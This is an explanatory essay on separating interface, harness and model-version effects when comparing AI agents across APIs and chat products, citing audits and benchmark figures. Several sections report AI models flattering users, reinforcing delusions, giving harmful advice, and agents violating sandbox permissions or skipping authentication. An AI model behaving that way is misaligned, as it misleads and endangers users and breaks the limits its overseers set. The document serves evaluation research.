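# Separating interface, model-version and architecture effects when comparing AI agents across deployment surfaces

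## What can differ when the same agent is compared on two surfaces?

An AI agent is a language model coupled to a program that gives it a task, carries out the actions it requests, and feeds back the results until the work ends. These actions might include running a command or opening a web page. People can use the same model through several routes. Software developers send it structured requests through an application programming interface (API), the public types to it in a chat product such as ChatGPT, and programmers run it from a command line or let it operate a browser. A *surface* is the whole of one such route.

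The same agent often behaves differently from one surface to another. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven chat systems with the corresponding APIs on identical prompts, and the chat versions scored lower on average. Such a gap could come from the channel, from the program around the model, or from the provider replacing the model without renaming it. When a comparison uses averages, the two averages may also cover different models, because the provider withdrew some between the measurements.

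Every surface combines an *interface* with a *harness*. The interface is the channel and format through which the agent receives tasks and returns answers or actions. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the program around the model that supplies its tools, memory, control loop and system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's words).

### One request, layer by layer

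Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is a convenient example because its source code is public. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Such a request can come from a person typing or from a test program that feeds in tasks and collects results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this kind of test program an evaluation harness and the program around the model an agent harness. Here, "harness" alone means the agent harness.

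Before any model receives the request, Codex adds model-specific instructions and a list of tools: a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search and whatever the user has installed. It also adds the current folder and a message stating which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. It sends all of this to an endpoint, the address at which a provider's server receives requests. The server adds its own system message to the prompt and passes everything to the model.

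The name in a request determines which model answers, but some names don't refer to a fixed version. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for gpt-5.6 went to a model named gpt-5.6-sol. Google moves its "latest" names, such as gemini-flash-latest, to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. A date in the name used to be a fair sign of a snapshot, but an undated name can now be a snapshot too. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, undated names have been fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation, while the short names of some earlier models are aliases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also lists an undated name as that model's default snapshot.

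*Version drift* occurs when the model behind an unchanged name changes over time. A snapshot keeps the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training) fixed, but the provider can still change other parts of the system. Anthropic warns that changes to request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic occasionally produce small differences in behaviour under a fixed name. *Retirement* means that the provider withdraws a model, after which nobody can run it again.

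In the README example, the model's first response is a tool call to print the file. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of these cycles. If the conversation exceeds a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The turn ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of a tool call.

The parser and the grader can also differ. A parser converts the model's text into actions or answers. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, point out that a strict parser counts a stray comma in a tool call as a failure, while a permissive one recovers the call and continues. A grader, which may be a set of software tests, another language model or a person, then scores the transcript or the outcome. The transcript and the outcome can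 disagree. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

A bare API call and a chat product differ at most of these points. Wang, Baumann and colleagues divide the pipeline into nine layers, and the main contrasts are these:

| Layer | Bare API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Structured request that the developer writes | Text box, possibly with preprocessing |
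| Context | Messages that the developer includes | Custom instructions and conversation history |
| System prompt | Whatever the developer adds | Hidden text from the provider |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Open to the developer | Provider's defaults |
| Tools | None unless the developer configures them | May start automatically |
| Model | Documented identifier | Menu choice, exact snapshot undisclosed |
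| Output | Raw response | Formatted text, possibly filtered |

An outsider cannot simply copy the right-hand column into an API request. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the prompt in Claude's apps, but these updates don't apply to the API. For current models, it publishes one version of the prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

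### What "architecture" means here

In machine learning, "architecture" usually means the design of a neural network's layers and the connections between them. In comparisons of agents across surfaces, it means how the harness arranges model calls, memory, tools and sub-agents (additional model instances that take over part of a job). Two products can therefore run the same neural network but have very different architectures in this second sense.

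*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*). At each step, *C* uses the current state to build the context, which includes instructions, tool descriptions and selected history. The model responds, *U* executes the response and updates the state, and *T* determines whether to stop. An agent is the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness. A harness that summarises old messages has a different *C* and *U* from one that keeps them in full, and its summaries may omit a detail that the model would have used.

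### A notation for the comparison

Let *Y*(*m*, *i*, *a*, *t*) be the rate at which a behaviour occurs when model *m* works through interface *i* under architecture *a* on date *t*, with the tasks and grader fixed. The architecture *a* includes the prompts and settings that come with the harness. Each combination of the four values is a *cell*. Ideally *m* is a specific snapshot. If an investigator knows only an alias and the model behind it is replaced, any resulting change in *Y* appears as a change with *t*.

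An experiment can only estimate *Y* from a limited number of trials. **Run-to-run variation** is the scatter of these estimates when nothing about the cell has changed. With *n* independent trials with the same chance of success, the standard error is √(*Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n*). At a rate of 50% and 100 trials, this is 5 percentage points, and two runs of the same cell will differ by 5 points or more about half the time.

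A **confound** is a second factor that changes along with the one under study. Suppose someone compares

*Y*(*m*, API, *a*₁, March) with *Y*(*m*, chat, *a*₂, June)

and credits the difference to the interface. The architecture and the date changed as well, and either could have produced the whole gap. The sizes involved are not trivial. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, of 45.9% under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anyone who met those figures under two different model names would have taken them for progress in models.

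Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, state the rule for avoiding this: a comparison of models is valid when the harness stays fixed. Codex ships separate instructions for separate models, so a tester who changes only the model name also changes part of the prompt, and *m* and *a* change together. The tester can override the bundled instructions with one file for all models, but that text may suit one model better than another.

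That risk is a case of **interaction**, the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For two models and two architectures it is

[*Y*(*m*₁, *i*, *a*₂, *t*) − *Y*(*m*₁, *i*, *a*₁, *t*)] − [*Y*(*m*₂, *i*, *a*₂, *t*) − *Y*(*m*₂, *i*, *a*₁, *t*)].

In a hypothetical example, a planning step raises the first model's score from 50% to 60% and lowers the second model's from 70% to 65%. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 10 − (−5) = 15 points. The average effect of the planning step is a gain of 2.5 points, which matches neither model's change.

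The *MedicalHarness* experiment measured interaction on real agents. Its authors ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and split every average score into parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + deviation of the single run.

The harness effect and the interaction between harness and model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes, and no harness was best for every model and task. That share depends on which models and harnesses were compared. If the five models had been closer in ability, the same harness differences would have made up a larger share. Many leaderboards could not produce such a figure because, as *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) notes, they hold either the harness or the model fixed and so do not measure the interaction.

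### The product question and the component question

A buyer choosing between two products, or a regulator concerned with what the public encounters, needs to know whether the deployed systems behave differently. This is the *product question*, and everything in the surface counts towards the answer, including hidden prompts and undisclosed model differences. An engineer who wants to repair a fault needs to know which factor causes the difference, which is the *component question*. To answer it, the engineer must change one argument of *Y* and hold the other three fixed.

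Comparing models and comparing products are both legitimate, but they call for different experiments. Zhu and colleagues want one standard harness for comparing models, while leaving product makers free to design their own. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, similarly advises that a standardised scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that assessing the frontier of capability requires testing the leading products. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several harnesses even when comparing models, because a single harness may favour some models for reasons specific to that harness. Using several is safer when interactions between model and harness are large, because even a widely adopted standard harness only shows how models rank under that harness.

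One result from the chatbot audit shows a difference between the API and the chat product but not which component causes it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues gave each system 100 pairs of posts about personal conflicts. The second post in each pair reversed the moral roles of the first, so a system that sided with the writer both times was probably flattering the writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in about 27% of trials through the API and 56% in the chat product. The researchers sent the prompts within seconds of each other, in fresh sessions with tools switched off, so date, tools and earlier conversation cannot explain the gap.

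This result answers the product question well. On these posts, for that subscription plan in spring 2026, the chat product sided with the writer far more often. But the hidden system prompt, the sampling defaults, the serving equipment and possibly the model snapshot all differed between the two conditions, and the provider does not disclose which snapshot answered in the chat window. The experiment measures only the combined effect of these and any other differences, which is about 28 points. Running the same two conditions a thousand more times would make that estimate more precise but would not show how much each difference contributed.

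### Why refusals, broken constraints and flattery need the same care

Most studies of harnesses measure whether agents complete tasks. The surface is at least as likely to affect other behaviours, because providers build some of its layers to shape them. For example, Anthropic includes text in its apps' system prompt to encourage behaviours such as discussing topics factually and objectively.

Refusals are easy to attribute to the wrong layer. Zhu and colleagues describe prompts that run normally through OpenAI's API but that a content filter rejects on Microsoft's Azure service. The filter's rejection looks like incompetence in a capability test, and it would look like caution on the model's part in a study of refusals.

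The harness may supply the constraint whose violation is being measured. Codex writes the permission message, so the same model behind a bare API has no such rule to break, and a violation rate of zero there would not be evidence of obedience. Enforcement can also vary between tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, a barrier that limits file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. A forbidden write could fail through one tool and succeed through another, so the investigator has to decide whether to count attempts or only completed violations.

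Even incidental details of the working environment can change an agent's behavior. In Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz describes tests in which folder names such as "poc" (proof of concept) led coding agents to skip authentication and simplify error handling. A tester could easily have concluded that those agents neglect security by default. Mastykarz adds that explicitly asking for production-ready code in the prompt usually overrides the hint.

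Flattery is also harder to measure than whether code works, because someone has to judge it rather than run a software test. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two human graders scored the same conversations for flattery, encouragement of delusions and six other behaviours, and their turn-level ratings correlated at only 0.41. The same grader therefore has to score both surfaces, or the grader becomes another confound. An investigator also can't correct API results by a standard amount, because the API version of ChatGPT-4o showed more harmful behaviour than its chat version, while the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed less.

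Some of the behaviours that matter most are rare. For customer-facing agents, Anthropic suggests looking at the probability that all *k* trials succeed. An agent that respects a constraint in 99% of independent tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a violation, so a test of that size can record violations on one surface and none on the other even when their true rates are equal.

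## How much does behaviour change between an API and a chat product?

On ordinary question-and-answer tests, scores differ by a few percentage points on average, and the API usually scores higher. The difference can be far larger for flattery, refusals and the handling of delusions, and its direction depends on the model and the date.

### Benchmark scores on both routes

The broadest controlled comparison is the audit by Wang, Baumann and colleagues. It tested seven systems, which were ChatGPT's GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking, three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking settings. Six of the nine benchmarks test general ability, including school mathematics (GSM8K), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). The other three test social bias (BBQ), specialist factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience)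 and flattery of people who describe a personal conflict (AITA). Between March and May 2026, each system answered every item five times through the API and five times through the chat product.

The researchers' software waited until every session had selected its model, opened a new chat and prepared the prompt, then submitted the prompt on both routes at almost the same time. It typed the prompts instead of pasting them because one chat product turned long pasted text into a file attachment. The software then removed the formatting from the chat answers, and the same procedure scored both sets. A researcher checked 1,280 answers, nearly all of which had been marked wrong or unreadable, and disagreed with the score on 17, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the results.

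Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chat products (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems averaged higher through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). A good part of the difference comes from the flattery test, where the gap was 11.9 points, compared with an average of about 2.4 on the other eight benchmarks. GPT 5.4 Thinking also scored 94% on WinoGrande through the API but 75% in ChatGPT. GPT 5.3 Instant scored about 3 points better in ChatGPT on HellaSwag, BBQ and AITA.

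The chat products were also less consistent. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of an item are both right or both wrong, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in chat. For GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, it was only 77.5% in ChatGPT. That gap also varied between trials, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with the roughly 4 expected if answers to the 133 questions varied independently. Something in the product probably changed between trials. A researcher who ran a single trial could easily have found a gap of 8 points or 30 points.

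The average rank correlation between API and chat product results was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It ranged from 0.07 on GSM8K to 0.96 on AA-Omniscience. API scores on GSM8K all lay between 97.9% and 99.1%, so a handful of answers could reorder the systems, and two batches of API runs would probably have ranked them differently too. Some reversals are harder to attribute to chance. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 1.3 points higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but 3.1 points lower in ChatGPT.

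To put the API-chat gap in context, the researchers compared GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4 Instant, both through the API. Ignoring direction, the two versions differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, while the API-chat gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 5.0 points. The paper's abstract compares a change of surface to "downgrading a full model version", but the newer version scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks and 1.3 points lower overall. The version difference was also measured with reasoning off, and the API-chat gap with reasoning on. Without WinoGrande, the API-chat gap falls to 3.3 points and the version difference to about 4. The results therefore support only the claim that the two are similar in size.

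### Rebuilding the chat product through the API

If hidden instructions cause the gap, adding them to the API requests should close it. For five of the systems, Wang, Baumann and colleagues placed texts that circulate publicly as the products' system prompts before the API queries. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat products' level and statistically indistinguishable from it. The accuracy gap did not close, with a reported mean absolute gap of 6.5 points before the change and 6.4 after it. A plain average of the 45 gaps in their appendix gives 3.8 and 4.2, which supports the same conclusion.

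The average stayed put because large effects ran in different directions. The flattery test shows this best (a higher score means less flattery):

| System | API | API with approximate prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

Adding the prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its chat score, but it pushed Gemini well past its own chat score and moved Claude further from its own. On HellaSwag, the prompt lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's score by 25 points, although the chat version had scored slightly better than the plain API. System prompts can evidently produce gaps as large as those observed. The circulating copies of the system prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so their failure to close the gap doesn't rule out the real prompts as its cause.

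Sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses among possible next words, mattered much less. The researchers varied them for four models on two benchmarks and found no significant change in any of the eight tests. Varying the reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may generate before it answers, made a significant difference in one test of eight, with a range of 2.2 points. But these tests covered only BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were already small, so we can't use them to determine whether a lower reasoning setting in ChatGPT explains the 19-point gap on WinoGrande.

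The researchers also could not confirm that both routes served the same snapshot, because the providers do not disclose which snapshot produces a chat answer. They used documentation and release information to match each label in a chat menu to an API name, and one of the API names was itself an alias, gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Submitting prompts simultaneously prevents an update from falling between the two measurements, but it does not remove a constant difference, such as a chat product running a version of the model with its weights stored at lower precision.

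### Dangerous questions

Companies add protections to their consumer products, so gaps should be larger on dangerous questions. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times on each route, over three days in March 2026. An automated classifier that was not given the route labelled whether each response directly answered the question. Direct answers made up 77.4% of API responses and 62.2% of consumer-product responses. For questions that clinicians had rated high-risk, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%. Across all questions, Gemini gave direct answers more often in the consumer product (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%).

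A system can give fewer direct answers without being more cautious. For someone who asks for help, a direct answer may be a crisis line number. The paper's examples of indirect answers also include messages saying that a search found nothing, which is a tool failure.

The API side was also mixed, with requests to GPT-5.3 and Grok going through Microsoft's Azure and requests to Claude and Llama going through Amazon's Bedrock. Cantor and colleagues checked Bedrock against Anthropic's own API on some prompts. If Azure's content filter blocked any questions, the API figures for GPT-5.3 understate how often the model answers directly.

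An earlier test found Gemini stricter on the web than through its API. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) submitted 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rated the web response as more heavily moderated in 18% of cases for both models, and the API response in 9% of cases for Gemini and 13% for GPT-5. GPT-4o matched human verdicts on moderation less than half the time, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The later result on Gemini may differ because of the newer model, the different questions or the five months between the tests.

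### Conversations about delusions

Tests that ask single questions miss behaviour that builds up over a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues had Kimi K2, an open-weight model, play a trusting user who is drawn to conspiracy theories or shows early signs of mania. They tried 14 opening messages on two ChatGPT models, through both the API and the chat product, which gave 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the chat product, research assistants copied the messages by hand between Kimi K2 and temporary chats on ChatGPT Plus accounts.

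Four of the eight graded behaviours were negative (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four were positive (pushing back, calming the conversation, redirecting it and suggesting outside help). Each instance was scored from 1 to 3 for strength, and one reply could contain several instances. The table gives the average totals per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

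| Model and route | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, chat | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

For ChatGPT-4o, the difference is large on both measures. Its score for suggesting outside help was 0.81 per turn in chat and 0.02 through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the API looks better, but the evidence is much weaker. Assuming the conversations are independent, the gap of 0.31 in negative behaviour has a standard error of about 0.8, so it may be noise. The gap of 1.83 in positive behaviour is a little under two standard errors.

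The difference also depends on the length of the conversation. ChatGPT-4o initially showed far more delusion reinforcement and escalation through the API than in chat, but the two had converged after about turn 15. Testing only the first five turns would have shown a much bigger difference than testing only the last five.

### A gap measured on one date

The researchers ran their API tests in early October 2025. They compared the results with those from the original run of SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted, in mid-August, soon after ChatGPT-5's launch. Both runs used the model name gpt-5-chat-latest, and the comparison covers the same 14 opening messages, with GPT-5 as the grader. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's API results barely changed between the two runs, so a change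 in the test procedure is an unlikely explanation.

Nobody tested the chat product in August, and this leaves the history of the gap open. Write the gap on date *t* as

*D*(*t*) = *Y*(API, *t*) − *Y*(chat, *t*).

Between two dates, the change in the gap *D* equals the change in the API's behaviour minus the change in the chat product's. If ChatGPT behaved the same in August as in October, the API was much worse than the chat product in August and somewhat better in October, so the gap changed sign. If ChatGPT changed in step with the API, the gap could have stayed the same while behaviour on both routes reversed. OpenAI's documentation supports a joint change, since it describes the alias as pointing to the snapshot then in use in ChatGPT, but the October measurement is consistent with both possibilities.

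Comparing results from different dates would be worse. In October, the API had a better balance than the chat product, but someone who compared the August API results with the October chat results would conclude that the chat product protects users from a harmful model.

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific reliability of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream biology rejects. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In February 2026, the API average was 75.0 and the web average was 5.5. The gap had grown from 3 points to almost 70, and someone who monitored only the API would have missed the change. The February web sample was just 15 answers to one prompt, of which thirteen were 0 and the others 40 and 42, but that is enough to show a shift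 this large.

Any reported gap between the API and the chat product therefore needs a measurement date, and a single measurement cannot show whether the gap will last. Detecting such drift is a separate problem.

### Real users' sessions

The audits of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used fresh or temporary chats, with memory off where possible, but ordinary users have chat histories, saved preferences and custom instructions. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own logged-in accounts. They compared the answers with those from repeated API calls to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, made without memory of earlier conversations.

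The answers users received varied more than the API answers on all nine requests for recommendations. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers and 35% of users' sessions. For Patagonia the figures were 91% and 37%. Answers to factual questions also varied more, and on one medical question the users between them received all four possible choices. But the researchers had picked benchmark questions on which the API answers already varied, so these results do not show how often personalisation changes a factual answer.

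Much of this variety is between users. One user might get nearly the same answer every day while another reliably gets a different one, and an API average describes neither. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of personal history from that of the rest of the chat product, since the system prompt and other settings also differed.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating personal context because it ran entirely through the API. The researchers added either a stranger's chat history or a short user profile to 514 multiple-choice questions and left the model unchanged. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with ten different histories gave at least one answer that it had not given in ten plain API runs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the figure was 25%, and its scores with added context were all lower than its lowest plain API score. Context alone can evidently change answers, although invented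 users may not resemble real ones.

### Two APIs, one model

The same model can behave differently even through two APIs from the same company. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, a report by AI safety researchers, describes a model that they had fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) to write ungrammatically. Almost 90% of its answers contained grammatical errors through OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, compared with only 10% through the newer Responses API. The researchers at first thought the training had failed, because OpenAI's testing page had switched to the new API by default.

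They guessed that the two APIs encode prompts differently. The newer one labels text as either input or output, while the older one uses a single label for both. A model fine-tuned with the old label might have learned to associate its new behaviour with that label. OpenAI had not confirmed this explanation. The other models they tested showed smaller differences, or differences only on particular prompts. They suspected that the problem was limited to fine-tuned models, but a commenter described a similar discrepancy in the standard gpt-4o-mini.

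This is the closest example here to a pure interface effect. Both channels used the same provider and fine-tuned model, and neither was a chat product, yet a behaviour that dominated on one almost disappeared on the other. The case is extreme, so it is weak evidence of the effect's typical size.

Sending API requests through an intermediary can also change results. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, after its results differed by up to 10 points from those of the providers' own APIs. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API conversations through OpenRouter, which may have affected the gap they measured.

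### What the gaps measure

These results are fairly direct evidence that API tests are a poor guide to what users of a chat product will encounter, especially for flattery and dangerous questions. The gap can also change within months, so anyone making a claim about ChatGPT should test ChatGPT itself and report the test date.

The results are much less informative about the interface. In the audit by Wang, Baumann and colleagues, both routes received the same plain text, and the scoring ignored differences in formatting. The remaining differences, such as the hidden system prompt and possibly the snapshot, were mostly in the harness or the model. Calling the 3.4 points an interface effect would attribute them to the part of the system that the researchers had worked hardest to equalise.

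A different model snapshot in the chat product could produce a gap of this size by itself. Switching from GPT 5.3 Instant to GPT 5.4 Instant while using the same access route shifted the average benchmark by 4.5 points and the flattery test by 14.4.

Grok may be a real example of such a substitution. In early November 2025, Scarso and colleagues found that the web version of Grok 4 had settled at an average rating of 71, while Grok 4 stayed at about 25 through the API. Later that month, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, scored 70 through the API, so the web product may have switched to that model. A new system prompt could also explain the jump, and the researchers could not determine the cause. If the web product did switch models, the 46-point gap between the API and the web was a difference between two models.

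## Can interface effects be told apart from architecture effects?

Interface effects can be told apart from architecture effects, but only if an experiment changes either how the harness presents its tools or how it arranges its work, and keeps the other fixed. Most comparisons change both, because a harness usually comes with its own interface. For example, the coding harness mini-swe-agent gives the model a single tool, a command shell. Replacing it with Claude Code changes the list of tools, the format of the model's actions and the control loop all at once.

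Comparisons between interfaces can also involve different models. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that view and tap an Android phone's screen with coding agents that send the phone text commands. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% through text commands, and the best screen-based agent the researchers ran completed 69.3%. The agents differed in more than their interface, although the researchers present it as the only variable. The screen-based agents used open vision models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, two of them trained on phone tasks, while the coding agents used general models, coding harnesses and a prompt full of advice about Android. Any of these differences could account for the 2.5-point gap.

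The same study has better evidence that interfaces matter. The researchers found no command-line solution for 13 of the 116 tasks, which included transcribing photographed receipts. They also wrote 45 kinds of task that are poorly suited to a touchscreen, such as changing many files at once or finding system information that no app displays. Command-line agents completed 61% to 69% of these, while screen-based agents completed 22% to 33%. The choice of tasks inflates that gap, but a better control loop is little help on tasks where the screen never shows the necessary information.

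### Changing the architecture

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked the same models largely the same questions while changing the architecture around them. The October 2026 version covers six models, four benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench for whether a model refuses the right requests. The fourth tests for sycophancy, defined here as agreement with the opinions of a user who has described their outlook.

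| Architecture | How it answers | Safe answers | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | One call | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | One agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, for up to five rounds | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the draft, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | One call splits up the question, workers answer the parts, and a last call combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

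The ReAct and multi-agent results fall within 2 points of the direct API, a margin Gringras set before collecting the data. The ReAct result is the weaker evidence of the two, because its harness calls the model again only after a tool call, and only 3,517 of 14,441 logged runs contained one. About three-quarters of the ReAct runs therefore answered in a single call, much as the direct API did.

The multi-agent average hides changes that cancel out. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 4.1 points, but on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer it fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions to look for biased answers may have caused this drop.

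A further experiment supports that explanation. Gringras built several harnesses that each made four calls and differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of its direct-answer level for every model. With insistent instructions to check for bias, it fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2. The wording of the prompts mattered more than the number of calls, and the main experiment can't separate an architecture's effect from that of its prompts.

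### How map-reduce changed the question

The large drop under map-reduce came mostly from TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell by 19.3 points, and from BBQ, where it fell by about 8. Both are multiple-choice tests. Consider a BBQ question that describes two people and asks which of them did something, with "cannot be determined" among the options. Under map-reduce it goes through these steps:

1. The first call receives the whole question, including the options, and writes sub-questions. One might ask for the relevant facts in the passage.
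2. Each worker receives only its own sub-question. It usually sees no options, so it answers in free text and does not know that "cannot be determined" is available.
3. The last call receives the original question and options along with the workers' answers, and must pick a letter.

Gringras logged the inputs to 150 of these runs, some of which used questions without answer options. Options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first call and in the same number to the last call. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The interface looked unchanged to the tester, who sent a multiple-choice question and got back a letter, but the architecture had turned the question into an open-ended one before it reached the workers.

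That kind of change can move scores considerably. In a separate experiment, Gringras put 220 matched questions to five models in both formats:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps include differences in grading. The experiment also included a harness that sent the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. With the question intact, the additional calls made almost no difference. The harness got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice questions right, the same number as the direct API, and 837 open-ended questions right, compared with 843 for the direct API.

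Open-ended answers scored higher on TruthfulQA and BBQ, yet map-reduce lowered both scores, so these format gaps alone do not explain the map-reduce loss. The loss more likely occurs because the last call has to fit the workers' free-text answers to options that the workers never considered.

Gringras tested this by adding the options to every worker's prompt, on 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions:

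| Model | Direct API (of 200) | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Losing the options explains most of the damage for Opus 4.6 but none of it for Llama 4. For GPT-5.2, the share of the damage it explains is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4% to 67%. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, and that instruction may itself have helped. Any remaining damage could come from splitting up the question.

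An architecture's name doesn't reliably show whether it has this problem. The software framework LangChain has a version of map-reduce in which workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, LangChain's version lost 4 points, while Gringras's lost 28. Anyone who logged what each call received would have seen the difference before comparing scores.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

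Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score across five models by just 0.4 points. But the share of cases in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. That is an interaction of 35.6 points on the same questions. Gringras excluded Gemini from the average after finding that an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the sycophancy questions.

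One possible reason is that some sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. This happened in 50% of Opus 4.6's cases and 26% of Llama 4's. Opus 4.6 resisted the user in 18.7% of the cases with such a mention and 46.0% of those without one. But the two groups contained different questions, and DeepSeek, which repeated these details most often (58%), lost only 4.2 points.

A more mundane explanation is that map-reduce disrupted each model's usual behavior. The gap between the most and least sycophantic models shrank from 38 points to 16. Llama 4 nearly always agreed with the user when asked directly, so almost any disruption would have raised its score. Its gain is therefore weak evidence that map-reduce makes a model more independent.

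### Changing the interface

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for a server to offer tools to a model. The server publishes a name, a description and a list of parameters for each operation, and many harnesses send the entire catalogue with every request. A command-line interface instead gives the model a shell, and the model relies mainly on what it learned about common programs in training.

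*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared the command line with another interface, using seven harnesses, five models and one GitHub job. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply and commit a supplied change, open a pull request and count some files. Five harnesses did the job through both interfaces. The other two, pi and Tau, support only the command line. The researchers checked the repository itself instead of relying on the agents' reports of success.

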